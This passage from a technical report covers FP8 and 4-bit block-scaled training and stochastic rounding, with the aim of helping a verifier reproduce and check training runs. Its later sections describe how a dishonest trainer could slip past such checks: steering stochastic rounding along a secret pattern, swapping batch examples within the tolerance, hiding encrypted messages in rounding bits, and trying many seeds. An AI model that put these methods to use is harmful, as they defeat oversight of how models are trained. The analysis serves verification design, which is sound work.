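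Scaling each tile separately spreads the differences between honest runs more evenly than using one scale for the whole tensor. Suppose 1% of activations differ by one bfloat16 spacing between two runs. About 1% of tiles then have a different largest value, and 3% to 12% of the values in those tiles round differently, which is 0.03% to 0.12% of all activations. With a single scale, the tensor's largest value has a 1% chance of differing, but if it does, 3% to 12% of all activations change at once. The average is the same, but with tiles a verifier can set a much lower limit on mismatches per tensor.

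The verifier doesn't need a history for DeepSeek's scheme, but it has to reproduce more rules. DeepSeek trained on H800 GPUs, which have a narrow FP8 accumulator like other Hopper chips. In a preliminary test, summing 4,096 products in this accumulator caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The program therefore moves the partial sum out after every 128 products, multiplies it by the scales and adds it to an FP32 total. A different interval would give different sums. The saved state keeps the main copy of the weights in FP32 and the optimiser's averages in bfloat16.

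A change to this scheme would not be visible in the training loss. In tests on two smaller models, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in bfloat16. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the models' sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

DeepSeek restricts some of its scales to powers of two, and NVIDIA's library does so by default when it scales FP8 tensors in blocks. If a tile's largest value differs by 0.5% between two runs, there is only about a 0.7% chance that a power of two lies between the two values and changes the scale. Even then, doubling the scale doesn't change the rounding, as with the loss scale, except for values smaller than about 1/14,000 of the tile's largest. The 4-bit formats use even smaller groups, of 16 or 32 values.

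## How MXFP4 and NVFP4 blocks share one scale

MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats in which neighbouring values share one scale, in blocks of 32 for MXFP4 and 16 for NVFP4. The largest value in the block sets the scale, as with DeepSeek-V3's tiles, so a tiny difference in that value between two honest runs can change the whole block.

Both formats store each value in E2M1, whose only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying the stored number by the block's scale gives the approximate original value.

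| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Format of the block scale | E8M0 (powers of two only) | E4M3 |
| Additional scale | none | one FP32 number per tensor |
| Bits per value, including the block scale | 4.25 | 4.5 |

MXFP4 belongs to the MX standard of Rouhani and colleagues. NVIDIA designed NVFP4 and describes it in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit matrices two to three times as fast as FP8 matrices.

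### How each format chooses its scale

To set the scale of an MXFP4 block, the MX standard takes the largest power of two no greater than the block's largest magnitude and divides it by 4, the largest power of two in E2M1. The program then divides every value in the block by this scale, rounds to the nearest E2M1 number and clips magnitudes above 6 to 6.

NVFP4 uses the largest magnitude in the whole tensor as well as the largest in the block:

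1. The program divides the block's maximum by the tensor's maximum and multiplies by 448, the largest E4M3 number.
2. It rounds the result to the nearest E4M3 number and stores it as the block scale.
3. It multiplies the stored scale by the tensor's maximum and divides by 2,688 (6 × 448). This gives the real scale, which maps the block's maximum to about 6.
4. It divides every value by the real scale and rounds to E2M1.

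Developers use several other rules for MXFP4, which the MX standard allows. NVIDIA divides the block's maximum by 6 and rounds up to the next power of two, so that no value is too large for E2M1. The function *compute_mxfp4_even_scale*, from the AI software company Modular, rounds the maximum before deriving the scale. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) also departs from the standard's conversion method, but for the 8-bit format in the same family.

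For a block maximum between 1.5 and 2, the standard's rule gives a scale of 0.25 and NVIDIA's gives 0.5. If the logarithms of block maxima are spread evenly, the two rules disagree on about 42% of blocks. The provider therefore has to declare the conversion rule as well as the format, as with INT8 weights.

### Two runs on either side of a scale change

Suppose the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 1.999999 in run A and 2.000001 in run B. Under the standard's rule, run A uses a scale of 0.25 and run B uses 0.5. In run A, the largest value divided by the scale is almost 8, so the program clips it to 6 and stores the equivalent of 1.5. In run B, the result is just over 4, which rounds to 4 and is stored as the equivalent of 2.0. A relative difference of one millionth between the original values becomes a difference of one third between the stored values.

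Suppose the largest value in an NVFP4 tensor is 7 in both runs. Each block's stored scale is then 64 times the block's maximum, rounded to E4M3. Since 128 and 144 are neighbouring E4M3 numbers, the stored scale changes from 128 to 144 when the block's maximum rises past 2.125, and the real scale changes from 0.333 to 0.375.

The table shows what each run stores for a few values. Apart from the maximum, the values are the same in both runs.

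| Value before conversion | MXFP4, run A | MXFP4, run B | NVFP4, run A | NVFP4, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.333 | 1.125 |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Block maximum | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

When the scale of an MXFP4 block doubles, many values stay the same because several representable numbers, including 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, are available at both scales. If the other 31 values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, about a quarter of them change, so about nine of the 32 values differ. Nearly all 16 values in an NVFP4 block change when its scale moves to a neighbouring one, even though the scale moves by only 7% to 12.5%, because the two scales have no representable number in common except zero.

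NVIDIA's rule for MXFP4 removes the jump in the block's largest value. The scale doubles when the block's maximum passes 3 (or 1.5, 6 and so on). Just below 3, the program stores the maximum as 6 with a scale of 0.5, and just above 3 it stores it as 3 with a scale of 1, so both represent 3. Only about five of the smaller values in a block round differently.

### How often the scale changes

If the block maxima of two runs differ by one part in a million, the chance that a power of two lies between them is log2(1.000001), or about 1.4 in a million. An NVFP4 scale has eight steps between one power of two and the next, so the chance that a step lies between the maxima is about 11.5 in a million. Both figures assume that the logarithms of block maxima are spread evenly.

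A single value can also round to a different E2M1 number while the scale stays the same. If values with a bell-shaped distribution differ by one part in a million between two runs, this happens to about 2.2 in every million.

| Per million blocks | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values that flip on their own | about 70 | about 35 |
| Blocks whose scale changes | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| Values that change with the scale | about 12 | about 170 |

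Scale changes therefore cause about one in seven of the differing values in MXFP4 and about five in six in NVFP4. The finer scale still makes NVFP4 more accurate. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format, the final loss was worse than with bfloat16 by about 1.5% for NVFP4 and about 2.5% for MXFP4.

### What grouped errors do to a tolerance

A verifier who sets a limit on the number of differing values by assuming that values differ independently will reject too many honest runs. In a million NVFP4 blocks, the calculation above gives about 205 differing values. If they were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 14, and an honest run would exceed a limit of 262 about once in 30,000 comparisons. But about 170 of the differences come in groups of roughly 15, so the standard deviation is about 51, and honest runs exceed the limit about 13% of the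 time.

A check on single blocks fails in a similar way if it assumes that flips are independent. Under that assumption, fewer than one in a billion NVFP4 blocks would contain two differences. But honest scale changes produce about 11 blocks with 15 differences per million, and the check would wrongly flag these as deliberate tampering.

Raising the limit to about 410 would accept nearly all honest runs, but it would also let a cheater alter about 200 values of its choice. A tighter method is to count blocks with different scales separately and count single flips only in blocks whose scales agree. The provider can also log its scales, which take one byte per block. As with logged overflow skips, the verifier uses a logged scale that differs from its own only if its own block maximum is close to the point where the scale changes.

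### Why bfloat16 inputs change the rates

The rates for a difference of one part in a million apply to weights, which training programs usually convert from the FP32 main copy at each step. But activations and gradients are often already in bfloat16 before conversion.

Scale changes become more common after rounding to bfloat16 because flips in earlier layers have already spread, not because of the rounding itself. If two runs differ by one part in a million just before rounding, the chance of a scale mismatch stays the same. Rounding only moves the point where the MXFP4 scale changes to 1.9961, the midpoint between 2.0 and the bfloat16 number below it. But if 1% of activations differ by one bfloat16 spacing between two runs, about 1% of blocks have a different maximum. There are 128 bfloat16 steps between one power of two and the next, so one in 128 of those blocks changes its MXFP4 scale,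 or 78 blocks per million. For NVFP4 the share is one in 16, or 625 per million. Both rates are about 54 times higher than for a difference of one part in a million.

NVFP4 also has a tensor-wide scale factor. If the tensor's largest value differs between two runs by one bfloat16 spacing, every nonzero value shifts by the same percentage, as with an FP8 tensor scale, and 4% to 9% of blocks get a different stored scale.

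The rule for rounding ties also matters with bfloat16 inputs. Dividing a bfloat16 number by a power-of-two scale leaves its significant digits unchanged, so many MXFP4 inputs land exactly halfway between two E2M1 numbers. The MX standard requires chips to support rounding ties to the even neighbour but permits other rules. Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, rounded ties to even in inference tests and away from zero when training language models. Two runs that differed only in this rule would store different numbers for roughly 0.7% of values. With FP32 inputs, exact ties almost never occur.

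### Transposed matrices

In training, the forward pass sums along the rows of the weight matrix. The backward pass multiplies gradients by the matrix's transpose, so it sums along the columns. Each block must lie along the direction in which the chip sums, so each weight belongs to two blocks with different maxima. A weight of 0.4 might become 0.375 in one pass and 0.5 in the other.

Rouhani and colleagues therefore keep two separately quantised copies of each weight matrix when training. A verifier has to reproduce both, and each copy has its own block maxima, which can fall on different sides of a scale change.

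NVIDIA instead gives each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale and copies it to every row of 16 that the chip reads. Transposing the matrix moves the square but keeps the same 256 weights together, so the forward and backward passes use identical values. NVIDIA did this to improve training, because with two versions of the weights the backward pass computes gradients for a slightly different function. Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, use squares of 32 × 32 for weights and gradients. On a 1-billion-parameter model, their final loss was 1.1% worse than in bfloat16, compared with about 2% for other block formats. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic in software, so their results don't measure differences between chips.

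Square blocks make differences between honest runs rarer but larger. Suppose the FP32 values of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix differ by one part in a million between two runs. With rows of 16, about 12 of the roughly one million NVFP4 blocks change scale, each affecting about 15 weights, and the transposed copy adds another 12. With 16 × 16 squares, there are 65,536 blocks, and nearly half of comparisons would show no scale change. When a scale does change, more than 200 weights change together. A limit calibrated on a few honest comparisons could easily fail to allow for such a change.

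### Measured differences between chips and layouts

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured how far MXFP4 training diverges between an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on each chip, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. Each run used the chip vendor's own MXFP4 matrix multiplication and bfloat16 attention, with shared definitions for everything else.

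The losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on educational web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest differences were 13.34% and 20.10%. Each step used one sequence of 4,096 tokens. The runs never restarted from shared weights, so later differences include accumulated drift. The experiment does not separate scale changes from other causes, such as different rounding in the two vendors' matrix units.

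When Rhyner and colleagues split the same model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16. Splitting a matrix can change which values share a block, and therefore their scale. It can also make each GPU round its part of a sum before the parts are added.

They also generated answers to 32 general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-8B and compared them with answers generated one at a time on one GPU.

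| Method | Identical answers, batch of four on one GPU | Identical answers, batch of four on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MXFP4 | 31 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Deterministic bfloat16 | 29 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| CertiSum | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Changing the batch size altered one answer in MXFP4 and three in bfloat16, a difference that could be chance. Changing the number of GPUs altered every MXFP4 answer.

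Summation order usually has no effect in MXFP4. Every product in a sum is a whole multiple of one small unit, because the E2M1 values have few digits and the scales are powers of two. In the web-text training run, an FP32 accumulator could hold 99.2% of the sums exactly, whatever the order. CertiSum checks at run time which sums are certain to be exact and recomputes the others without rounding. It also assigns values to blocks by their position in the full tensor, so splitting the matrix doesn't regroup them. With these changes, the AMD and NVIDIA runs matched bit for bit for all 200 steps. On the AMD chip, a training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 at the larger input sizes, and up to 77.3% longer at the smaller ones.

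A literature search found no comparable measurement for NVFP4. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to extend to NVFP4 because an E4M3 scale is a small whole number times a power of two. The extension would need new checks and new GPU programs.

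## Stochastic rounding in 4-bit training

A 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes, so round-to-nearest turns many small gradients into zero and rounds others in the same direction at every step. Developers of 4-bit training therefore round gradients up or down at random. Two honest runs that draw different random numbers disagree on about a third of the rounded values, even on identical chips. If both runs use the same random numbers, they disagree as rarely as they would with round-to-nearest.

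### How stochastic rounding works

Let a and b be the representable numbers just below and just above x. Stochastic rounding returns b with probability

q = (x − a) / (b − a)

and returns a otherwise. For example, E2M1 has no number between 1 and 1.5, so 1.1 becomes 1.5 with a probability of 20% and 1 with a probability of 80%. The average result is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the average error is zero. Round-to-nearest returns 1 every time.

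Stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors, on average, than round-to-nearest. If values are spread evenly between two neighbouring representable numbers a distance s apart, the mean squared error is s²/6 for stochastic rounding and s²/12 for round-to-nearest.

Stochastic rounding also keeps small updates from disappearing. Near 0.01, bfloat16 numbers are 0.000061 apart. If each training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of that size, round-to-nearest returns the old weight every time. Stochastic rounding moves the weight by 0.000061 about once in six steps, which is the right amount on average. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified these lost updates as the main obstacle to training entirely in 16-bit arithmetic.

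Very small updates still cause delays, because a weight may go many steps before it first changes. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) minimised a simple function with a learning rate that shrank to 0.00001. FP32 needed 4,600 steps, and bfloat16 with stochastic rounding needed 7,700 on average. With a minimum learning rate five times higher, bfloat16 with stochastic rounding also took about 4,600 steps.

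According to El Arar and colleagues, the error in a sum of n terms under stochastic rounding grows, with high probability, only with √n × u. TAO gets this rate for round-to-nearest, instead of the worst-case n × u, only by assuming that errors average zero.

In the earlier example of adding 1.0 to a bfloat16 total 4,096 times, the total stalled at 256 under round-to-nearest. Under stochastic rounding, each addition between 256 and 512 has a 50% chance of raising the total by 2, each addition between 512 and 1,024 has a 25% chance of raising it by 4, and so on. The final total averages 4,096, with a typical error of about 200.

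This random error can also approximate the differences between chips. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) rounds the results of a model's ordinary arithmetic stochastically, repeats the run, and measures how much the outputs vary. Tools of this kind typically need at least ten runs. A verifier with only one type of chip could use this variation as a first estimate of a tolerance. This estimate might be too low for the gap between two tensor cores that drop digits, because dropping digits shifts every sum of positive terms in the same direction.

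### Where developers use it

Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications in a training step. The forward pass multiplies weights by activations. The backward pass multiplies weights by gradients to get the gradients for the previous layer. The update multiplies gradients by activations to get the gradient for each weight. A developer can choose a rounding rule for each of the six inputs.

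Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, tested the six choices one at a time on a 350-million-parameter model in NVFP4. Stochastic rounding lowered the training loss when they applied it to the gradients in either multiplication or to the activations in the update, and raised it in the other three cases. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a similar result for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, where training diverged when NVIDIA rounded activations or weights stochastically. Stochastic rounding probably does harm in these cases because its average error per value is larger than that of rounding to nearest.

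Tseng, Yu and Park (2025), in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, kept the forward pass in bfloat16 and used stochastic rounding for every input to the other two multiplications. Ozkara and colleagues stored everything in bfloat16 and rounded stochastically only when writing the updated weights.

| Work | Format and largest model | Training tokens for that model | Stochastic rounding | Round-to-nearest | Result |
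|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | MXFP4 backward pass and update, 6.7 billion parameters | 21 billion | Gradients, weights and activations in the backward pass and update | None in MXFP4 | Validation loss 2.27, same as bfloat16 |
| Chmiel and colleagues | NVFP4, 7 billion | 200 billion | Gradients, and activations in the update | Weights, and activations in the forward pass | Average accuracy on six tasks 57.4%, against 57.9% in bfloat16 |
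| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4, 12 billion | 10 trillion | Gradients | Weights and activations | 62.58% on the MMLU-Pro exam, against 62.62% in FP8 |
| Ozkara and colleagues | bfloat16, 6.7 billion | 20 billion | Updated weights | Everything else | Perplexity 10.05, against 10.11 with FP32 weights |

The NVIDIA run is by far the longest, and NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in bfloat16. Chmiel's and Tseng's groups both simulated the 4-bit arithmetic in software, so their results show how well the models learn but not how much two chips differ. In Ozkara's comparison, perplexity was 11.64 with bfloat16 weights rounded to nearest. Ozkara's group chose the learning rate separately for each method, and stochastic rounding usually worked best with a higher one. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between FP32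 weights and stochastically rounded bfloat16 weights in a fine-tuning test.

Longer runs depend more on unbiased rounding. When Tseng and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, the perplexity gap to bfloat16 was about 0.1 without stochastic rounding and zero with it. Chmiel and colleagues explain why using a quadratic loss. If rounding adds a constant bias μ to the gradient and the loss has curvature λ, the weight settles at a distance μ/λ from its best value, and further training does not bring it closer.

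### Random Hadamard transforms

An outlier raises the scale of its whole block, which makes the rounding of its neighbours much noisier. Many developers reduce this noise by mixing the values before rounding:

1. The program flips the sign of some entries according to a random list of +1s and −1s.
2. It multiplies each group of 16 or more values by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. Each result is a combination of the whole group, which spreads an outlier over all of them.
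3. It does the same to the other input of the matrix multiplication.
4. It rounds both inputs and multiplies them. The two transforms cancel in the product, so the result needs no reverse transform.

Tseng and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of a dot product. Without the transform, the bound grows in proportion to the block length times the largest magnitude in each input, while with it the bound grows with the logarithm of the block length and depends on the overall sizes of the two inputs. The transform also makes small gradients less likely to become zero.

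NVIDIA applies 16 × 16 transforms only to the inputs of the update, and its 12-billion-parameter model trained worse without them. NVIDIA used one random sign list for all layers and the whole run, because new signs for every transform gave no further benefit. A verifier can treat such a list as part of the declared settings. Tseng's algorithm draws a new sign list in each backward pass. Two runs with different signs round entirely different numbers, so a verifier needs the signs to check any rounding. Because the transform mixes its inputs, a difference in one input also slightly changes all the transformed values, including the one that sets the block's scale.

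*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) recommends both random Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding for a mixture-of-experts model. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes a deterministic method that uses a Hadamard transform without random signs. With all three multiplications in MXFP4, this method made training stable, while training with stochastic rounding alone did not converge. The model needed 8% to 9% more tokens to reach the target perplexity. The failed runs apparently used stochastic rounding in the forward pass, which Chmiel's group and NVIDIA both found harmful, so they do not show that stochastic rounding of gradients is unsuitable for MXFP4. A deterministic method would still help a verifier, who could repeat the rounding without a seed.

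### Two honest runs with different random numbers

Suppose two runs round the same x with independent random numbers. They disagree if one rounds up and the other rounds down, which has a probability of

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The probability that two runs round x differently is one half if x lies midway between its neighbours, and zero if the format can represent x exactly. Averaged over all positions between the neighbours, it is one third. Each disagreement equals the full spacing s, so the mean squared difference is s²/3. In a vector of 4,096 values, about 1,365 differ.

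The average assumes that values are spread evenly between neighbouring representable numbers. Gradients often include many values close to zero, which round differently less often. A gradient of 0.01, between neighbours 0 and 0.5, rounds differently in the runs only about 4% of the time.

Tseng and colleagues describe a common way to implement stochastic rounding. The program adds a random number between −s/2 and s/2 to x, then rounds to the nearest number in the format. If two runs add the same random number, their values stay a distance d apart, so by the earlier flip rule, they store different numbers with probability d/s.

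The random shift also makes the rule hold for structured inputs, where it failed under round-to-nearest. In a tensor filled with one repeated value, drawing a separate shift for each entry flips a fraction d/s of the entries.

The table compares the two cases for values between 1 and 2 that differ by one millionth before rounding. The E2M1 column assumes a block scale of 1.

| | bfloat16 (s = 0.0078) | E2M1 (s = 0.5) |
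|---|---|---|
| Values that differ, independent draws | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Root-mean-square difference, independent draws | 0.0045 | 0.29 |
| Values that differ, same draw | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Root-mean-square difference, same draw | 0.000088 | 0.00071 |

With the same draw, the coarser format again has fewer mismatches but a larger root-mean-square difference. With independent draws, the share of mismatches is the same in both formats, and improving the accumulator does not reduce it.

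Ozkara and colleagues encountered this problem within a single training run, in which several devices each held a copy of the model and applied the same update to it. When the copies drew different random numbers for rounding, their weights drifted apart. Training could diverge at a high learning rate, and at lower rates it ended with a worse loss. If the update puts a weight near 0.01 halfway between two representable values, two copies of that weight move apart by about 0.000035 per step. If the steps are independent, the difference would grow to about 0.00035, or 3.5% of the weight, after 100 steps. They fixed this by giving every device the same random state for the weight update. An auditor's re-run, like another copy of the model, would drift from the original if it drew different random numbers.

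### A check that needs no seed

A verifier without the random numbers can still check each rounding. If both sides agree on the inputs of an operation, the verifier recomputes its result x in FP32 and finds the nearest numbers above and below x in the target format. An honest trainer must have stored one of these two, so the verifier rejects anything else. If x is so close to a representable number that a small difference between the two sides' FP32 results could put it on the other side, the verifier has to accept three values: that number and its neighbours on both sides. If the FP32 results differ by up to one millionth and the target format is bfloat16, this happens to about one value in 3,900 just above 1.0.

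For block formats, the verifier first checks the scale. After the check, it continues with the trainer's stored values, because its own random rounding would give the next operation different inputs, so the trainer must keep the rounded tensors. In NVIDIA's run, each step used 736 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the gradients for one layer with 5,120 outputs contain about 31 billion values, or 17 gigabytes in NVFP4. A verifier could request these values only for a few randomly chosen steps or for the operation in dispute.

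With stochastic rounding, almost every rounded value has two acceptable results, so a dishonest trainer can choose up to one bit per value, or 512 bytes for a vector of 4,096 values. In the earlier example, which used round-to-nearest and an FP32 accumulator, the trainer could choose only 16 bits. In the gradients for the one NVIDIA layer, the trainer could choose up to 3.9 gigabytes per step.

Statistical tests can remove some of this freedom. The verifier knows x, so it can calculate the rounding error of each stored value. In an honest vector of 4,096 values, the errors add up to roughly zero, with a standard deviation of about 26 spacings. A trainer who rounds everything up produces a total of about 2,048 spacings and fails. The mean squared error should be close to s²/6, whereas round-to-nearest gives s²/12 and choosing either neighbour with equal probability gives s²/3. The verifier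 can also group the values by q and check that, for example, about 30% of those with q = 0.3 rounded up.

A trainer can pass all of these tests and still steer the result. Suppose it picks a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, half of each, and applies these rules:

| Position of x | Where the pattern is plus | Where the pattern is minus |
|---|---|---|
| q below 0.5 | Round up with probability 2q | Always round down |
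| q at or above 0.5 | Always round up | Round up with probability 2q − 1 |

On average across the two signs, the trainer rounds up with probability q, as an honest trainer would, so the mean error is zero and the mean squared error is s²/6. But each value moves by an average of s/4 in the direction of its sign in the secret pattern. Over 4,096 values, this adds up to about 1,024 spacings along the pattern, whereas honest rounding would typically give about 26. A verifier can detect the push only by testing that pattern or one close to it. It could test directions with an obvious purpose, such as the gradient for a particular piece of text, but it cannot test every direction.

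Tests also cannot prevent hidden messages. The trainer can encrypt a message so that its bits look random, then use those bits in place of random numbers when it rounds. The stored values still follow the correct probabilities. This can hide about 0.72 bits per value on average, or about 370 bytes in a vector of 4,096 values. The average is below one bit because a value close to one of its neighbours nearly always rounds to it, so its rounding can carry little information.

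### From one rounding to one weight update

The random errors partly cancel when the program adds up the products for many tokens, but some noise remains in the gradient of each weight. Chmiel and colleagues calculated its effect on one step of plain gradient descent. Let g be the gradient, η the learning rate, H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and σ the standard deviation of the rounding noise in each gradient entry. The expected change in the loss is

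−η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + σ² tr(H)).

The first term is the reduction in loss from following the gradient. The last is the increase in loss caused by the noise, where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. With the best possible learning rate and some simplifying assumptions, they found that training stops being effective when the typical gradient entry falls below about √3 times σ. In a test on a 60-million-parameter model, switching to more precise gradients removed the gap in loss between 4-bit and full-precision training. They also recommend ending 4-bit training with a short phase that uses bfloat16 gradients.

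In plain gradient descent, two honest runs with independent draws produce updates to each weight that differ by about √2 × ησ. This difference is about 82% of the size of the update at Chmiel's threshold, and 14% when the gradient is ten times larger than the noise. A tolerance set early in training may therefore be too tight near the end, when gradients are small relative to the noise.

Adam reduces the immediate difference because, at the usual setting, each new gradient contributes only 10% to its running average of gradients. If two runs start a step from the same saved state with gradients at the threshold, their updates differ by roughly 4% to 7% of the learning rate. With NVIDIA's main learning rate of 0.00045, this is about 0.00002 to 0.00003 per weight, or at least 20,000 FP32 spacings for a weight of 0.01. The noise stays in the running average during later steps and can eventually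 move the weight by up to about 70% of the learning rate.

A similar estimate shows how much cheating such a tolerance could hide. The gradient also varies at random with the examples in a batch, with standard deviation σ_b. Replacing a share f of the examples with others of the same kind changes each gradient entry by an amount with variance 2fσ_b², while changing the rounding seed gives a variance of 2σ². The two effects have the same size if f = σ²/σ_b².

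If most of a batch's gradient is this random variation, then f is one third at Chmiel's threshold, so a trainer could replace about 245 of NVIDIA's 736 sequences and change the weights no more than an honest trainer with another seed would. If the gradient is ten times larger than the rounding noise, f is 1%, or about seven sequences. At the threshold, replacing the whole batch, as a different data order would, changes the gradient by only about 1.7 times as much as a new seed does. These figures are calculated from the size of the noise, not measured, and the verifier might still recognise a replacement from the direction of the change.

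The difference between two runs is much smaller when they use the same random draws. Suppose 1% of the gradients differ by one bfloat16 spacing before conversion to NVFP4. About one value in 6,400 then rounds to a different NVFP4 value, and a few blocks change scale. At Chmiel's threshold, the resulting change in the weight gradient is at most about as large as the effect of replacing one of the 736 sequences.

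## Reproducing stochastic rounding from a committed seed

Stochastic rounding adds little to the differences between honest runs when the trainer and the verifier use the same random numbers. The trainer could therefore commit to a seed before training, usually by publishing its hash, and the verifier could later use the seed to generate the same numbers. The seed alone is not enough, because one seed can produce different numbers on two chips, and two chips can round a value differently even with the same random number. A trainer who chooses the seed can also try many seeds and keep the one whose result is most useful to them.

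### How chips round at random

When a chip converts an FP32 number to bfloat16, it keeps 8 of the 24 significant bits and drops the other 16. To round stochastically, it adds a random 16-bit integer to the low 16 bits before dropping them. If the sum overflows 16 bits, it carries into the kept bits and the value rounds up. If the dropped bits are worth a quarter of the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, a quarter of the random integers cause a carry, so the value rounds up 25% of the time.

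Graphcore's *Stochastic rounding*, an article from the British chip maker, gives the rule in one formula. If x is the value measured in spacings and R is a random integer with r bits, the result is

⌊x + R / 2^r⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The number r is the random-bit width. If r is smaller than the number of dropped bits, the lowest dropped bits have no effect, and the probability of rounding up can only be a multiple of 1/2^r. With three random bits, a value that should round up 70% of the time does so only 62.5% of the time. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding*, showed that this biases the results and that the bias disappears as r grows.

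The next table gives the random-bit widths from the 2026 survey by El Arar and colleagues. A dash means the specification does not include the conversion.

| Conversion | Bits dropped | Graphcore | NVIDIA Blackwell | AMD MI300 | Intel patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | 13 | 13 to 24 | 13 | — | 13 |
| FP32 to bfloat16 | 16 | — | 16 | — | 16 |
| FP32 to FP8 E4M3 | 20 | — | up to 16 | 20 | — |
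| FP32 to FP8 E5M2 | 21 | — | up to 16 | 21 | 21 |
| FP16 to FP8 E4M3 | 7 | 7 to 11 | — | — | — |
| FP16 to FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 8 to 11 | — | — | 8 |

Graphcore's widths vary because the chip has to drop more bits from very small numbers. AMD's next chip generation adds FP16, bfloat16, 6-bit and 4-bit results. Google's Ironwood chip also rounds stochastically, but Google had not published the details when El Arar and colleagues wrote.

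Most of these widths are larger than accuracy requires. El Arar and colleagues suggest that r should be about half of log2(n) for a sum of n terms, which is 6 bits for 4,096 products. A verifier needs the trainer's width to repeat each rounding, even if another width would be just as accurate.

### One random word, two results

NVIDIA's and AMD's instructions both take a 32-bit random word as an input, so a program can give both chips the same word. Suppose each chip converts 1.0625 to E4M3, where the neighbouring values are 1 and 1.125, and the random word is 61,440. El Arar and colleagues do not say which bits of the word each chip uses, so assume both use the lowest bits.

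The value lies 0.5 spacings above 1. The AMD chip uses 20 bits, so it adds 61,440 / 1,048,576, or 0.06 spacings. The total is 0.56, so the chip returns 1. If the NVIDIA chip uses 16 bits, it adds 61,440 / 65,536, or 0.94 spacings. The total of 1.44 causes a carry, and the chip returns 1.125.

Under this assumption, the two chips would round about 32% of values differently, almost as many as with independent random numbers. If both chips took the highest bits of the word instead, their random fractions would agree to 16 binary places, and they would round only about one value in 140,000 differently. The programmer could remove the remaining mismatches by setting the last 4 of AMD's 20 random bits to zero, so that they never cause a carry.

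This fix depends on knowing how each chip uses the random word. LLVM's *Add missing rounding modes in fp16x2 conversions*, a change to a widely used compiler toolkit, requires the random bits as an input for stochastic rounding, and its description links to NVIDIA's bit layouts for FP16 and bfloat16. For NVIDIA instructions that convert four values with one word, El Arar and colleagues found no description of how the two halves of the word are used for the two pairs of values. A 32-bit word has at most 8 separate bits for each of four values, so using more bits per value would make some values share bits.

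The software also determines which random word each value gets. In a code contribution for NVFP4 conversion, syed-ahmed (2025) describes a GPU program that converts eight values at a time. It loads four random words but uses only two, which keeps the output layout the same as in the round-to-nearest version. A program that used all four words would give most values different random bits, even with the same seed and chip.

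### Three variants in a draft standard

IEEE's draft standard for machine-learning formats, P3109 (IEEE, 2026), defines three variants of stochastic rounding. The table shows when each variant rounds up a value whose exact probability of rounding up is q, and how often it does so with three random bits. The last column gives the average error when converting bfloat16 to E4M3 with three random bits, calculated from formulas in *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (Fitzgibbon and Felix, 2025).

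| Variant | Rounds up if | q = 0.7 | q = 0.5625 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticA | ⌊2^r × q⌋ + R ≥ 2^r | 62.5% | 50% | 1/32 of a spacing too low |
| StochasticB | ⌊2^(r+1) × q⌋ + 2R + 1 ≥ 2^(r+1) | 75% | 62.5% | 1/32 of a spacing too high |
| StochasticC | 2^r × q, rounded to the nearest integer, + R ≥ 2^r | 75% | 50% | 0 |

StochasticA adds bits and truncates, which rounds q down to a multiple of 1/2^r. StochasticB and StochasticC round q to the nearest multiple and differ only in exact ties, which StochasticB rounds up and StochasticC rounds to the even neighbour.

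The choice of variant can decide whether training works. Fitzgibbon and Felix trained a small language model on Shakespeare and rounded its weights to an 8-bit format with E4M3's precision after every update, using three random bits. With StochasticA, the loss fell at first and then rose rapidly, but StochasticB and StochasticC trained stably. StochasticA also diverged on a 350-million-parameter model. With round-to-nearest, lost updates stopped the small model's loss from improving.

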